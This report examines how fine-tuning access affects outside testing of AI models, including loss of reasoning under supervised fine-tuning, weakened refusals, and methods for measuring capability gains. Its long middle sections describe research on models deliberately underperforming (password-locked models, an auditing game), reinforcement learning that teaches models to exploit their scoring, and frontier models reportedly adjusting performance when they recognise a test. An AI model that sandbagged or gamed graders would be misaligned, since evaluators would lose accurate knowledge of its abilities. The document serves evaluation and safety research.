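Suppose a reasoning model is asked for the concentration of a salt solution. Before fine-tuning, it has a 99% chance of reasoning first and a 1% chance of answering immediately. The training example gives the answer immediately, so the penalty is −ln(0.01), or about 4.6, and training adjusts the weights to reduce it. Once the model has a 99% chance of answering immediately, the penalty is only about 0.01. Nothing in the examples rewards the model for reasoning first, so it stops doing so, even on questions where reasoning would have helped.

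Google Cloud says in its guide for Gemini 2.5 and 2.0 that during fine-tuning the model "learns from the training data and omits the thinking process". It advises customers to turn thinking off or set it to the lowest level for tuned tasks, which can improve results and reduce costs. This suits a business with a narrow task, but a tester who wants to know the most a model can do on hard problems may get a fine-tuned model that scores below the original.

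In *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) measured the loss of working-out in four open-weight reasoning models with 7 or 8 billion weights. They fine-tuned adapters on chemistry questions whose answers included explanations but no separate working-out. Every 100 training steps, they tested the models on 256 questions each in chemistry, mathematics and programming, and counted how often a response included complete, non-empty working-out.

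In chemistry, Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B stopped producing valid working-out, while their accuracy rose to between 50% and 57%. A tester who looked only at the scores would have thought the training had gone well. The damage was easier to see in mathematics, which the models had not been trained on. With its default format, Qwen3-8B still wrote valid working-out in 60% of its responses and got 98% of those right, but its overall accuracy was 80%, so it got only about half of the remaining questions right. Some of those questions may have been harder, so the missing working-out may not explain the whole gap.

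The format of the training examples also affected whether models kept writing out their reasoning. Some formats omit the reasoning, while others include empty markers where it would go. In chemistry, Llama-R1-8B lost all its reasoning with the first format but kept it in 71% of responses with the second. In mathematics, Qwen3-8B did better without the markers. The models' default formats therefore did not reliably preserve reasoning. These were small models, and although a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 also lost its reasoning, the percentages may not carry over to the largest closed models. Google's description of Gemini suggests that fine-tuning weakens reasoning in those models too.

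Turning thinking back on after training doesn't necessarily restore a model's reasoning. *GRADE* (2026) trained an adapter for a model that evaluates AI tutors. With thinking on, the model's score on one measure fell from 0.72 to 0.22. It had room for 1,024 tokens (pieces of text) of reasoning but left it empty, then wrote mathematical solutions instead of the required labels. *Why2Speak* (2026) trained a model on decisions about when to intervene, without the reasoning behind them. The model improved with thinking off, but with thinking on it scored 0.367, against 0.536 for the untrained model, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Trying to restore the reasoning through prompts made its decisions even worse.

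Testers can reduce this loss of reasoning by changing how training treats it. Twist and colleagues left the empty reasoning sections in the training examples but excluded them from the penalty, so training no longer directly rewarded the model for leaving them blank. Three of the four models then kept much more of their reasoning. Llama-R1-8B, for example, ended with valid reasoning in 62% of its chemistry responses instead of none. The fourth model, Olmo-3-7B, still often broke off partway through.

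Another approach is to add working-out to the examples. Twist and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5-mini write it. This preserved the reasoning of three models well, but Olmo-3-7B gave valid working-out in only 22% of its mathematics responses. *Why2Speak* used working-out that the model had written itself, keeping only the cases where it led to the right decision. The model continued to reason but didn't improve on hard cases, because the training data contained only problems it could already solve. All these methods require control over the training, which a tester has with open weights. On a hosted service, the host decides which methods are possible.

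The effect is therefore real, but neither company gives it as a reason for keeping a model closed. OpenAI offered supervised fine-tuning on the GPT-4.1 models, which don't reason before answering, but only reinforcement fine-tuning on o4-mini. This is consistent with wanting to protect the models' reasoning, though that motive is an inference from the lists. Google sells supervised fine-tuning on models that can think and leaves customers to accept the drawback.

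### Why reinforcement fine-tuning keeps the reasoning, and what it demands

Reinforcement fine-tuning avoids this problem because it reinforces the whole high-scoring response, including the reasoning that led to the answer. If careful reasoning produces better answers about salt solutions, training reinforces that reasoning too. The customer supplies only the questions and the grader, so the method works even when the developer hides the reasoning. Google Cloud lets customers train Gemini 3.5 Flash with either minimal or high thinking.

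The main requirement is a reliable grader. OpenAI advises customers to check that experts working independently, with the same information as the model, reach the same answers. It also warns against tasks a model can pass by guessing. On a chemistry question with four options, a random guess is right a quarter of the time, and training then reinforces whatever bad reasoning came before the guess. Asking for a number and a unit instead prevents most of these lucky guesses.

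The host may also limit how answers are graded. *OpenAI now has an RL API which is broadly accessible*, a post on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, says that customers of OpenAI's service couldn't use humans or other companies' models as graders, and couldn't combine running code with a model's judgement. A tester who needed a professional chemist to mark chemistry answers would have had to find an automatic substitute.

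The method also needs far more computation than supervised fine-tuning. For 500 chemistry questions with 50-token answers, one pass of supervised fine-tuning processes 25,000 tokens of answers. If a reasoning model attempts each question eight times and writes 2,000 tokens per attempt, it generates 8 million tokens, 320 times as many, not counting the grader's computation. OpenAI tells customers that these jobs tend to take longer than supervised fine-tuning or preference tuning. The cost rises with the length of the reasoning and the cost of running the model, so a developer's strongest reasoning model is likely to be its most expensive one to offer.

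Despite the expense, OpenAI and Microsoft have allowed fine-tuning of at least one frontier reasoning model. According to youngju.dev (2026), a personal blog, OpenAI put reinforcement fine-tuning for GPT-5 in private beta in October 2025, when it announced AgentKit, its tools for building AI agents. GPT-5 was then two months old. Microsoft later offered this fine-tuning to approved customers.

Google also lets customers run supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement fine-tuning. A tester could use the supervised stage to teach the model the answer format and the reinforcement stage to improve its chemistry. The tester would be wise to check between stages that the model still writes out its reasoning, because reinforcement can only strengthen behavior that the model already shows at least occasionally.

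### Weakened refusals

In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, even when the customer doesn't intend it. Stanford HAI (2024) summarised their research for policymakers. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same risk.

Developers who offer fine-tuning try to control the risks before and after training. OpenAI screens training files, citing "product safety reasons", and also screens test files. When it launched GPT-4o fine-tuning in 2024, it said it continuously ran automated safety tests on customers' fine-tuned models and monitored how customers used them. According to the Alignment Forum post, OpenAI also applied moderation to reinforcement fine-tuning by default, which could hinder safety research, but it might agree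 to remove it. Stanford HAI warned in 2024 that none of the available protections was guaranteed to work.

Refusals matter more when a model can do more damage. If fine-tuning can weaken refusals and screening sometimes fails, a developer might accept the risk for a small model but not for its best one. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades companies' safety practices, reports that Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities. It also reports that when Anthropic released Fable 5, a successor with safeguards, in June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered its suspension within days on national security grounds. A company under such scrutiny has a strong motive to stop customers from altering its safeguards.

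A tester needs more than a motive to report that a developer withholds fine-tuning because of biological or cyber risks. The tester needs a statement from that developer, for example in the model's safety documentation. OpenAI's public timeline doesn't mention biological or cyber risk levels, and neither do the parts of its email that Sawers quotes.

The way OpenAI closed its service also suggests that safety was not the main reason. The company stopped new customers from training GPT-4.1, an old model far from its strongest, but gave active customers eight more months to train it. A developer alarmed about misuse would more likely have closed the service to everyone at once. In the same month, Microsoft widened access to training for GPT-5, a stronger model. Microsoft's approval requirement could be a safety measure, but it could equally be a way to ration scarce computing power.

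Safety may be the reason in some cases, but it supports vetting customers more clearly than a complete ban on fine-tuning. Google and Anthropic already check which organisations may use their models for defensive security work. They could, in principle, do the same for fine-tuning, although automatic screening still could not easily distinguish a tester's file of hazardous chemistry questions from a criminal's.

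### Hidden reasoning and copying

Developers have commercial reasons to hide a model's reasoning, because competitors can use it to train their own models. DeepSeek used this kind of training to make Llama-R1-8B, one of the models that Twist and colleagues tested. It trained a Llama model mainly on reasoning from its own, much larger DeepSeek-R1.

Fine-tuning could in theory expose reasoning that a developer wants to hide. A customer might write a grader that rewards long, detailed explanations, and the model might learn to move some of its hidden reasoning into the visible answer. The customer could then collect those answers and train another model on them.

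But competitors can copy a model without fine-tuning it. Twist and colleagues got GPT-5-mini, a closed model, to write step-by-step working for their chemistry data just by querying it, and a competitor could do the same on a larger scale with any model it can query. Hosted fine-tuning doesn't hand over the weights either, so withholding it adds little protection beyond hiding the reasoning and watching for suspicious use. Protecting trade secrets therefore looks like the weakest of the possible reasons for withholding fine-tuning, and a developer's silence wouldn't show whether it played a part.

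### How well the reasons fit Google's choices

Google is a useful test because it offers both kinds of fine-tuning on a recent reasoning model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, but neither on its strongest models. It has offered broader access in the past. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Protecting Safeguards from Fine tuning* (November 2025) named Gemini 2.5 Pro as the Google model under assessment and listed it among the models that customers could fine-tune. By June 2026, the institute was assessing Gemini 3.1 Pro, but 2.5 Pro was still the only Pro model on its list of tunable models.

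This history counts against a purely technical explanation. Gemini 2.5 Pro reasons before answering, and Google offered supervised fine-tuning on it despite the effect on its thinking. Reinforcement fine-tuning avoids that effect, but Google offers it only on 3.5 Flash. The trade-secret explanation is no stronger, because customers can train 3.5 Flash at its high thinking setting.

OpenAI's argument that customers no longer need fine-tuning fits Google well if it is limited to expensive models, but not as a general claim, because Google kept adding tunable models through 2026. Businesses often fine-tune a cheap model to make it good enough for one job, such as sorting a million support tickets. They have less to gain from training an expensive model that can already do the job from a prompt. That would explain why Google concentrates on tuning for its Flash and Flash-Lite models. The higher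 cost of training and serving a large model would be another reason.

The pace of releases may explain the gaps within the Flash range. An adapter works only with the model it was trained on, so for each new tunable model the host must test the training service and keep the model available for customers who use it. Supporting both 3.7 Flash and its close successor, 3.8 Flash, would have taken a lot of work for little added benefit, and skipping one is an ordinary engineering decision. Safety concerns don't easily explain this gap, because Google opened the newer of the two models to tuning.

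Safety could also explain why Google has not opened Gemini 4 to fine-tuning. Google may have judged that 2.5 Pro was safe for customers to train but that Gemini 4 Argon is not. On the evidence up to late November 2026, cost and weak demand explain most of the pattern without assuming a safety concern. If Google opens Gemini 4 Flash-class models to fine-tuning but keeps Argon closed, safety, cost and weak demand will all remain possible explanations. If it opens Argon, safety will become much less likely as an explanation.

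### What the AI Safety Index rewards

Outside ratings could give developers another reason to restrict fine-tuning. The Future of Life Institute's index includes an indicator, "Protecting Safeguards from Fine-tuning", on whether companies stop customers from removing safety measures. The institute treats releasing a model's weights as the main danger, because anyone who has them can train the safeguards away. It considers hosted fine-tuning acceptable on the grounds that the company's core safety filters stay active.

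The index therefore doesn't explicitly reward companies for refusing hosted fine-tuning. In the Summer 2026 edition, with evidence up to 3 June, the institute describes the hosted services of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google without criticism. But the indicator doesn't clearly reward companies for offering fine-tuning either. When a company publishes nothing about fine-tuning its frontier models, the institute treats the option as unavailable to the public. In xAI's entry, the institute credits the company with protecting its frontier weights, lists no hosted fine-tuning, and doesn't describe that absence as a shortcoming.

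Meta's case shows how the indicator can conflict with testers' interests. In November 2025, Meta's entry recorded that the company had released the full weights of its frontier model, Llama 4 Maverick, without safeguards against tampering. By the summer of 2026, Meta's leading model was Muse Spark, and the entry recorded that Meta protected its frontier weights. This change counts as an improvement on the indicator but was a loss for outside testers, who could train the Llama model themselves.

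The indicator also treats hosted fine-tuning as safer than the evidence supports. Qi and colleagues weakened refusals in models including ChatGPT-3.5, whose weights OpenAI had not released. Hosted services have added protections since then, but a company's filters don't prove that the model behind them still refuses as it did before fine-tuning.

The effect on a company's grade is probably small. Reviewers give one grade for each of six areas, and this indicator is one of nine in the "Current Harms" area. The institute doesn't set how much each indicator counts, so nobody can calculate how much this one contributed. Z.ai, which released the full weights of its frontier model, received a C− in that area, while Meta received a D− and xAI an F even though both kept the weights of their frontier models private.

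Other indicators in the index could benefit testers. One covers whether independent experts get meaningful access to a model before its release, and another counts model access as one way a company can support outside safety research. A developer could earn credit under these by letting vetted testers fine-tune a closed model, without offering fine-tuning to the public or releasing the weights.

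## How much fine-tuning can change a test result

How much fine-tuning changes a test result depends mostly on why the model was failing before the training, and a tester can't infer it from a developer's reasons for withholding access. In one experiment, a single training example restored abilities that a model had been hiding across many tests. In another, a well-funded fine-tuning effort by OpenAI barely changed a model's hacking scores.

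### Measuring the gain

The fine-tuning gain is a model's score after fine-tuning minus its score with the best prompting alone, on the same test. If a model gets 62% on a chemistry exam with the best prompt the tester can find and 74% after fine-tuning, the gain is 12 percentage points.

To measure how much fine-tuning changes a test result, the tester divides the questions into a training set, a practice set and a final test set. The tester tries prompts on the practice questions and keeps the best one, then fine-tunes the model on the training set, using the practice questions to decide when to stop. The original model, given the best prompt, and the fine-tuned model then answer the final test questions, which the tester has not used to choose the prompt or train the model. Without a practice set, the tester would have to pick the best of many prompts or training stages by their final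 test scores, and some of the apparent gain would be luck.

Both versions also need the same tools, time and number of attempts. The tester can put some of the training examples into the prompt, so that the unmodified model sees them too. Otherwise the gain partly measures how hard the tester worked on each version. (Giving several developers' models equal training is a separate problem.)

Small gains can easily be due to chance, so the tester should compare the two versions question by question. Suppose fine-tuning raises the score on a 100-question test by 10 points. If 14 answers change from wrong to right and 4 from right to wrong, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 3% of the time. If 25 change from wrong to right and 15 from right to wrong, the gain is still 10 points, but the probability rises to about 15%. McNemar's test formalises this comparison. In *Auditing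 Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) counted a model as holding back only if the difference was at least 10 points and significant on this test, at 100 samples.

### Abilities hidden behind a password

When a model fails a question, a tester usually can't tell whether it lacks the ability or needed a better prompt. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* by deliberately hiding abilities. They trained models to answer well when the prompt included a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. The score with the password showed what each model could do, so the researchers could then fine-tune the model and measure how much of that ability returned without the password.

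Their main experiments used open-weight models with about 7 billion weights. The models wrote code, solved mathematics problems, explained errors in code, and answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, an exam covering many academic subjects. The researchers used half of the problems to create the locked models, 30% for fine-tuning, and 20% to measure the result.

On the three tasks with long answers, one good example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 examples did little better than four. MMLU needed a few hundred examples, perhaps because a model can learn less from a single-letter answer than from a full solution. With good examples, the models came close to the scores they got with the password on every task except explaining code errors, where a large gap remained.

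Poor examples limited the gain no matter how many the researchers used. When the examples came from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked models did better than Llama 7B but often stayed far below their password scores. Greenblatt and colleagues note that this weakens the conclusions of tests such as Anthropic's in 2024, which fine-tuned Claude 3 on examples from an earlier Claude. A tester who can't produce expert answers may therefore underestimate a model even with full fine-tuning access.

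The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, without any examples. It recovered most of the hidden performance in coding and in explaining code errors. It recovered less in mathematics, because the locked model imitated a weak model so bad at the subject that training had few correct solutions to reinforce.

These hidden abilities may have been unusually easy to recover, because the researchers had just trained the models to use them whenever the password appeared. When they instead built the password lock into tiny models with 18 million weights from the start of training, recovering the ability took two to four times as many examples, though still a small number. A real model might also hide an ability for more complicated reasons than a missing password.

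In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter and colleagues compared several ways of bringing out hidden abilities, using multiple-choice questions and coding tasks. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) reports that prompting and fine-tuning could both work in their tests, but activation steering, which alters a model's internal calculations while it runs, failed. Hofstätter and colleagues recommended fine-tuning, but a tester without training access can still sometimes uncover a hidden ability by prompting.

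The 2026 paper disputes the result on steering. Its version of steering matched fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions in eleven locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights. But testers can't steer a closed model, because steering requires access to the model's internals. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) acknowledges that its similar methods need access to the weights, and that anyone with that access can already use supervised fine-tuning. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (November 2026) still described supervised fine-tuning as a strong approach and the most widely adopted one.

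### When the tester doesn't know what is hidden

Unlike a real tester, Greenblatt and colleagues knew which models had hidden abilities. Taylor and colleagues, a group from UK AISI, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic, recreated a tester's uncertainty in a game between two teams. The red team prepared five models. Two of them, Cedar and Oak, had abilities hidden behind a password. The other three had none, but two of these had odd habits meant to look suspicious, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives. The blue team had to work out which models had hidden abilities. It had 160 person-hours without training the models, then another 80 in which it could train them.

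Without training the models, the blue team classified only one of the five correctly. It judged only Cedar fit for deployment, although Cedar was deliberately underperforming on many tasks. Cedar had learned to imitate the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B so closely that its mistakes looked genuine. Prompting raised Cedar's scores less than those of Llama 3.1 8B, which was not hiding any ability.

In the second phase, the blue team trained the models repeatedly on one correct answer per test, written by a Claude model. Cedar's scores rose above even its password scores, and the team confidently identified it. The team still misjudged three of the five models, partly because it ran out of time. It never trained Oak on the only test where Oak held back, a set of hacking challenges in which a model has to find a hidden piece of text. When the researchers did this after the game, Oak's score rose by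 about 35 points.

Training also raised the scores of some models that hid nothing. The table lists cases, including some where the training example came from a different test.

| Model | Was it hiding an ability? | Source of the training example | Test | Change in score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oak | Yes, in hacking | Hacking challenges | Hacking challenges | About +35 |
| Oak | Yes, in hacking | Reasoning puzzles | Hacking challenges | No improvement |
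| Cedar | Yes, on many tasks | Hard science questions | Hacking challenges | +17 |
| Baobab | No | Hard science questions | Hard science questions | +10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | Reasoning puzzles | Reasoning puzzles | +10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | Coding problems | Reasoning puzzles | +10 |

A 10-point gain is therefore poor evidence that a model was deliberately holding back. This is a serious problem for testers trying to catch a deceptive model, but less so for those who only want to know what a model can do. Baobab's prompted score on the science questions was too low, whatever the reason, and training corrected it. Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing underperformance may be easier than detecting it, and recommend that developers train on examples from the test's subject.

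The kind of training mattered too. Teaching the models to stop refusing harmful requests nearly eliminated refusals but recovered none of the hidden abilities, and scores on most tests fell. Earlier studies had more success with this method, but their training data was much more similar to the test questions.

The study has several limits. Both Cedar and Oak started as Llama 3.3 70B, and the tests all had clear correct answers. The blue team also chose the training stage with the largest improvement on the test itself, which may have inflated the gains. That could explain part of a 10-point gain, but hardly all of Oak's 35-point gain.

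### Smaller gains on reasoning models

OpenAI found much less to recover in a recent reasoning model. Before it released its open-weight gpt-oss models, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues studied what a skilled, well-funded attacker could get out of the larger one, gpt-oss-120b (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They trained versions of it to stop refusing and to perform as well as possible in biology or hacking, then compared these with the original, other companies' open-weight models and OpenAI's closed model o3.

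In biology, scores rose substantially on many tests. The original model scored zero on one set of long-answer questions because it refused to answer them, while the trained version beat the human expert baseline. The trained model still scored below the experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. The researchers attribute most of the overall improvement to removing refusals and adding web browsing. Only part of the improvement is a fine-tuning gain in the sense used here, because a tester could also give the original model a browser.

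Training made little difference to hacking performance. The original model never refused, and browsing rarely helped. Scores on professional-level challenges rose slightly, but within the margin of error. Supervised fine-tuning produced no improvement. On longer exercises in a simulated network, every model scored zero unless it received hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly, misusing tools and abandoning promising approaches too soon. OpenAI had already trained the original model extensively on this kind of work, so Wallace and colleagues weren't surprised by the small gain.

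Overall, the trained versions scored below o3. This is good evidence that fine-tuning can add little to a reasoning model that already attempts the task, but it comes from only one model, released in August 2025. The researchers acknowledge that larger training sets or better tools might have produced higher scores. OpenAI also had an interest in the outcome, since the results contributed to its decision to release the model.

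Supervised fine-tuning can lower a reasoning model's score, as it did in *Why2Speak*. Taylor and colleagues warn that training on examples from a different model could disrupt a reasoning model's own style. *An empirical study of methods for SFTing opaque reasoning* found that training a model on its own reasoning also lowered performance, so this isn't a complete solution.

Combining methods may work better. *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* describes a capable model that researchers trained to hold back on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and competitive programming. They then tried to recover its real performance using only weaker models as supervisors. When the supervisor was moderately weaker, supervised fine-tuning on its answers recovered nearly everything. When it was much weaker, they had to add reinforcement learning after the supervised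 fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning alone almost always taught the model to exploit the scoring instead of doing better work.

A tester who can use only reinforcement fine-tuning, as on GPT-5, might therefore train the model to a high reward and learn little about its ability. However, the evidence comes from short, single-step tasks, and The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb* cautions that the hidden behaviour may be more superficial than in a model that learned to deceive on its own.

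### Bringing out an ability or teaching one

A model that scores high after fine-tuning may already have had the ability, or it may have learned it from the fine-tuning examples. Greenblatt and colleagues make a similar distinction for prompts. In their terms, a model possesses an ability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, and a reasonable prompt doesn't itself supply the ability. Asking a model to translate like a professional is reasonable, but pasting a French–English dictionary into the prompt isn't.

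A tester has more reason to worry if fine-tuning brings out a dangerous ability the model already has than if it teaches the model a new one. If a handful of examples is enough to bring out the ability, people with few resources could probably do the same, but fewer people could manage it if the model has to learn from thousands of expert examples. Testers can't tell the two cases apart from scores alone, because a model with a hidden ability and a model without it may start from the same low score and finish at the same high one.

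Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, measure how much useful information a model takes in during training. Just before the model trains on each example, the tester records how unexpected the correct answer was to it, in bits. An answer to which the model gave a 1-in-32 chance counts as 5 bits, because 2⁵ is 32. The excess description length, or EDL, is

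EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n · L

Here ℓ₁ to ℓₙ are the values for the n training examples, and L is the finished model's average on new questions of the same kind.

Suppose two models each train on 100 chemistry questions, and the loss for both falls from 5 bits per answer to 0.5. The first model reaches 0.5 after two examples, so its EDL is 2 × (5 − 0.5) = 9 bits. The second improves steadily and averages 2.75 bits over the training, so its EDL is 100 × (2.75 − 0.5) = 225 bits. Their scores before and after training could be identical, but the second model took in 25 times as much information. Training probably brought out chemistry knowledge already in the first model and added new knowledge to the second.

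*Bits That Count* used the measure on several model families and types of task, and found that bringing out an ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a similar level. Sometimes a single example was enough. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* instead limited the number of weights that training could change. Changing 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights recovered up to half of the improvement from full fine-tuning, and changing thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. The pattern also held for reasoning models. These improvements are measured against models that had only initial pretraining, so they would overstate the gain over a well-prompted finished model.

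EDL depends on the training settings, so a tester should compare models only under the same procedure. It also requires the model's probabilities during training, which a hosted service may not provide. Finally, learning an answer format can look like learning the subject. In the chemistry example, much of the early improvement might come from learning to write "0.250 mol" on its own line. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend scoring only the answer itself.

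One simpler check is to vary the number of training examples. A tester can train separate copies of the model on 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256 examples and see whether the score jumps at once or climbs gradually. An early jump suggests that the model already had most or all of the ability before fine-tuning.

A tester can learn more by changing what the training examples contain. For example, the tester could train a copy on very easy chemistry questions with perfectly formatted answers. If its score on the hard exam rises as much as it does after training on hard examples, the training mainly fixed the format. Greenblatt and colleagues trained their locked models on the weak model's own answers. Scores still rose slightly on two of the four tasks, and better knowledge in the examples can hardly explain that.

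Examples from another subject are useful for the same reason. If training on physics improves chemistry scores, the examples probably didn't teach the chemistry. But a lack of improvement proves little. Training Oak on reasoning puzzles didn't improve its hacking, even though it had a hidden hacking ability.

The final test also has to contain problems that a model can't solve by copying. In the auditing game, one example brought most models close to 100% at tic-tac-toe. The opponent always responded the same way, so a model could win every game by repeating the moves it had seen.

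Finally, the tester should check what else the training changed. In the study of opaque reasoning, some models were prompted to underperform. Training broadly damaged their ability to follow instructions in the prompt, including the one to underperform, which made it look as if training had restored their abilities. A short test of instruction following before and after training would reveal this damage.

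Even with good checks, the result can be ambiguous. Oak improved by 13 points with its password but by about 35 with training. The password result shows that Oak was hiding some ability. The other 22 or so points could come from skills the training example taught, ordinary weaknesses it fixed, or ability the password didn't fully unlock.

### Whether good prompting is enough

Redwood Research describes how a developer could justify relying on prompts alone. The developer starts with a helpful-only model and lists the reasons it might underperform. Many of these would also affect the model during its helpful-only training, so the training would probably remove them. For example, if a model avoids dangerous subjects in general, the developer can correct this by including some of them in the training.

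A model could still hold back only on a few important tests. The developer has to argue separately that this is unlikely, and Redwood Research suggests three kinds of evidence: the model can't work out how to hold back, its scores fit the trend from earlier models, and it does better on easy questions than on hard ones, as an honest model would. The essay's author thought that models at the time couldn't hold back this selectively.

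OpenAI's hacking results also support relying on prompts and tools, since further training brought out little that the original model hadn't already shown. Newer models also follow instructions better, which supports the same approach.

A tester can't confirm any of this on a model that only its developer can train. Small gains on gpt-oss-120b don't show that Gemini 4 Argon would also gain little. Prompting alone can't settle the question either, because Cedar responded weakly to prompts, just as a model with no hidden ability would have. Taylor and colleagues also point to research in which frontier models recognised that they were being tested and adjusted their performance to match weaker systems, which makes it harder to assume that current models couldn't selectively underperform. The argument for prompting also assumes a helpful-only model, which an outside tester may not have.

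This objection shows only that a prompted score may be too low. How much it matters also depends on what the tester wants to know. Redwood Research distinguishes between limiting what people could do with a model and limiting what the model might do when an unexpected input in real use triggers dangerous behaviour. If no customer can fine-tune a closed model, a tester studying misuse by customers needs only the methods those customers have, such as prompts, tools and repeated attempts. The lack of fine-tuning access matters much more if someone might steal the weights, the developer might allow fine-tuning later, or the model might be hiding something.

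Fine-tuning access wouldn't remove all doubt about what a model can do. A model that could tell training from normal use might perform well during training and then hold back again afterward. *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* found that training failed to stop models from holding back when they could tell the two apart. A fine-tuned score is therefore usually a better estimate of a model's ability, but the model may still be capable of more.

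### When to expect a large gain

Fine-tuning is likely to raise a score a lot when the model refuses many questions, when the test uses an unfamiliar format, or when the model may be hiding an ability. The gain is likely to be small when the model attempts every question, handles the format and tools well, has already been trained extensively on similar work, and fails through ordinary mistakes. Supervised fine-tuning could lower a reasoning model's score, especially if the examples contain no reasoning. If it does, the prompted score is the better estimate of the model's ability.

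The tester can roughly estimate the gain from fine-tuning by sorting the failures from the prompted test. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 chemistry questions right, refuses 12, answers 8 in a form the marking program can't read, and gets 20 wrong. It got 75% of the 80 questions with readable answers right. If it did equally well on the other 20 after fine-tuning, its score would rise 15 points to 75%. The refused questions may be harder than average, so the real gain could be smaller. The tester may also recover some of those points without training, by using a helpful-only model or a more flexible marking program.

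Whether 15 points matters depends on the decision the test supports. If the pass mark is 70%, the missing fine-tuning could change whether the model passes. If the pass mark is 90%, it probably wouldn't, unless the model is hiding an ability. Sorting the model's failures can't rule that out, because Cedar's deliberate mistakes would have looked like ordinary wrong answers. Where a hidden ability would have serious consequences, the tester should report the prompted score as a minimum and leave open how much higher a trained score might be.

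## Giving different models the same fine-tuning

A tester who sends the same five hundred examples to two fine-tuning services may still train the two models very differently. One service might update its model's weights four times as often as the other, at a learning rate the customer never sees. To compare the models fairly, the tester has to find out which training settings each company lets customers control.

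### Training data

Training data is the easiest thing to hold constant, but fine-tuning services have different limits on the length of each example. In December 2025, Google Cloud allowed up to 131,072 tokens per training example for its Gemini 2.5 and 2.0 models. It also offers fine-tuning for open-weight models, with much lower limits. The table combines the December 2025 figures for Gemini with the November 2026 figures in Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models*.

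| Model on Google Cloud | Longest training example (tokens) | What the training changes |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 131,072 | An adapter of size 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 131,072 | An adapter of size 1, 2, 4 or 8 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 12,288 | An adapter |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8,192 | An adapter or all the weights |
| Qwen 3 32B | 8,192 | An adapter or all the weights |
| Gemma 4 31B | 8,192 | An adapter |
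| Qwen 3 14B | 8,192 | All the weights |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2,048 | An adapter |

Each example in a shared dataset has to fit the lowest token limit among the models. An example of 10,000 tokens would fit the limits for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen 3.8 27B but not Llama 3.3 70B. Developers also divide text into tokens differently, so the tester should count each example's tokens with every model's own tokenizer and leave some margin.

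Google's caps on total dataset size rarely matter to testers. For Gemini 2.5, a dataset could contain up to 10 million text examples, or 300,000 examples with images or other media, in a file of at most 1 gigabyte. The file size is usually the tighter limit, since 10 million examples would fit only if they averaged about 100 bytes each.

A service may also drop examples from a file it has accepted. If a dataset for Llama 4 Scout contains even one image, Google Cloud removes every text-only example. A tester who uploaded 400 text-only chemistry questions and 100 labelled diagrams would train the model only on the diagrams.

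### Method and adapter size

More developers offer supervised fine-tuning than any other method. The other methods are harder to match across companies, even when two companies offer the same method and a suitable model.

Reinforcement fine-tuning is an example of the problem. In June, Google Cloud listed only Gemini 3.5 Flash as available for it, while an August version of its guide also lists Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The example job in Google Cloud's *Quickstart* uses a batch size of 32 and 16 attempts per prompt. Google's *Interface ReinforcementTuningHyperParameters* defines batch size as the number of prompts in each training step, so the model makes 32 × 16 = 512 attempts before each update. At the example's limit of 32,768 tokens per attempt, one update could involve almost 17 million tokens.

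AWS's *RFTHyperParameters* allows batch sizes from 16 to 512 "training samples" on Amazon Bedrock, where a sample could mean one prompt or one attempt. A batch of 32 matches Google's if a sample is a prompt, but if it is an attempt, the Bedrock model learns from a sixteenth as many attempts per update. The tester should find out which meaning applies and match the number of attempts per update.

OpenAI's *Fine Tuning* describes beta, a setting specific to preference tuning that controls the penalty for moving away from the original model. Customers can enter a number or let OpenAI choose one automatically. Two models trained on the same pairs of answers could change by different amounts because one had a higher beta.

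Using the same adapter size for different models also treats them unequally. If one model's tables of weights are twice as wide as another's, an adapter of size 8 adds twice as many trained weights to each table, but those weights are half as large a share of the table. Google lets Gemini customers choose the adapter size, but not which tables get an adapter. OpenAI lists no adapter size among its settings for preference tuning.

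Qwen Cloud, which trains Alibaba's Qwen models, gives customers more control by letting them set the adapter's rank, r, and its strength, α, which is 16 by default. The formula for an adapter multiplies its effect by α/r, so at α = 16 a rank of 8 doubles the effect and a rank of 32 halves it. A tester who copies the rank from one service to another without checking α may change the strength of the training by accident.

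### Passes, batch size and learning rate

More developers let customers set the number of passes through the data, or epochs, than any other setting. If customers leave it blank on Gemini, Google picks a default based on the size of the dataset, according to Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning*. A tester who wants to train every model on each example three times has to set the number of epochs to three.

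Even then, the models may get different numbers of updates. With n examples, E passes and a batch size of b, the number of updates is about

U = E · n / b

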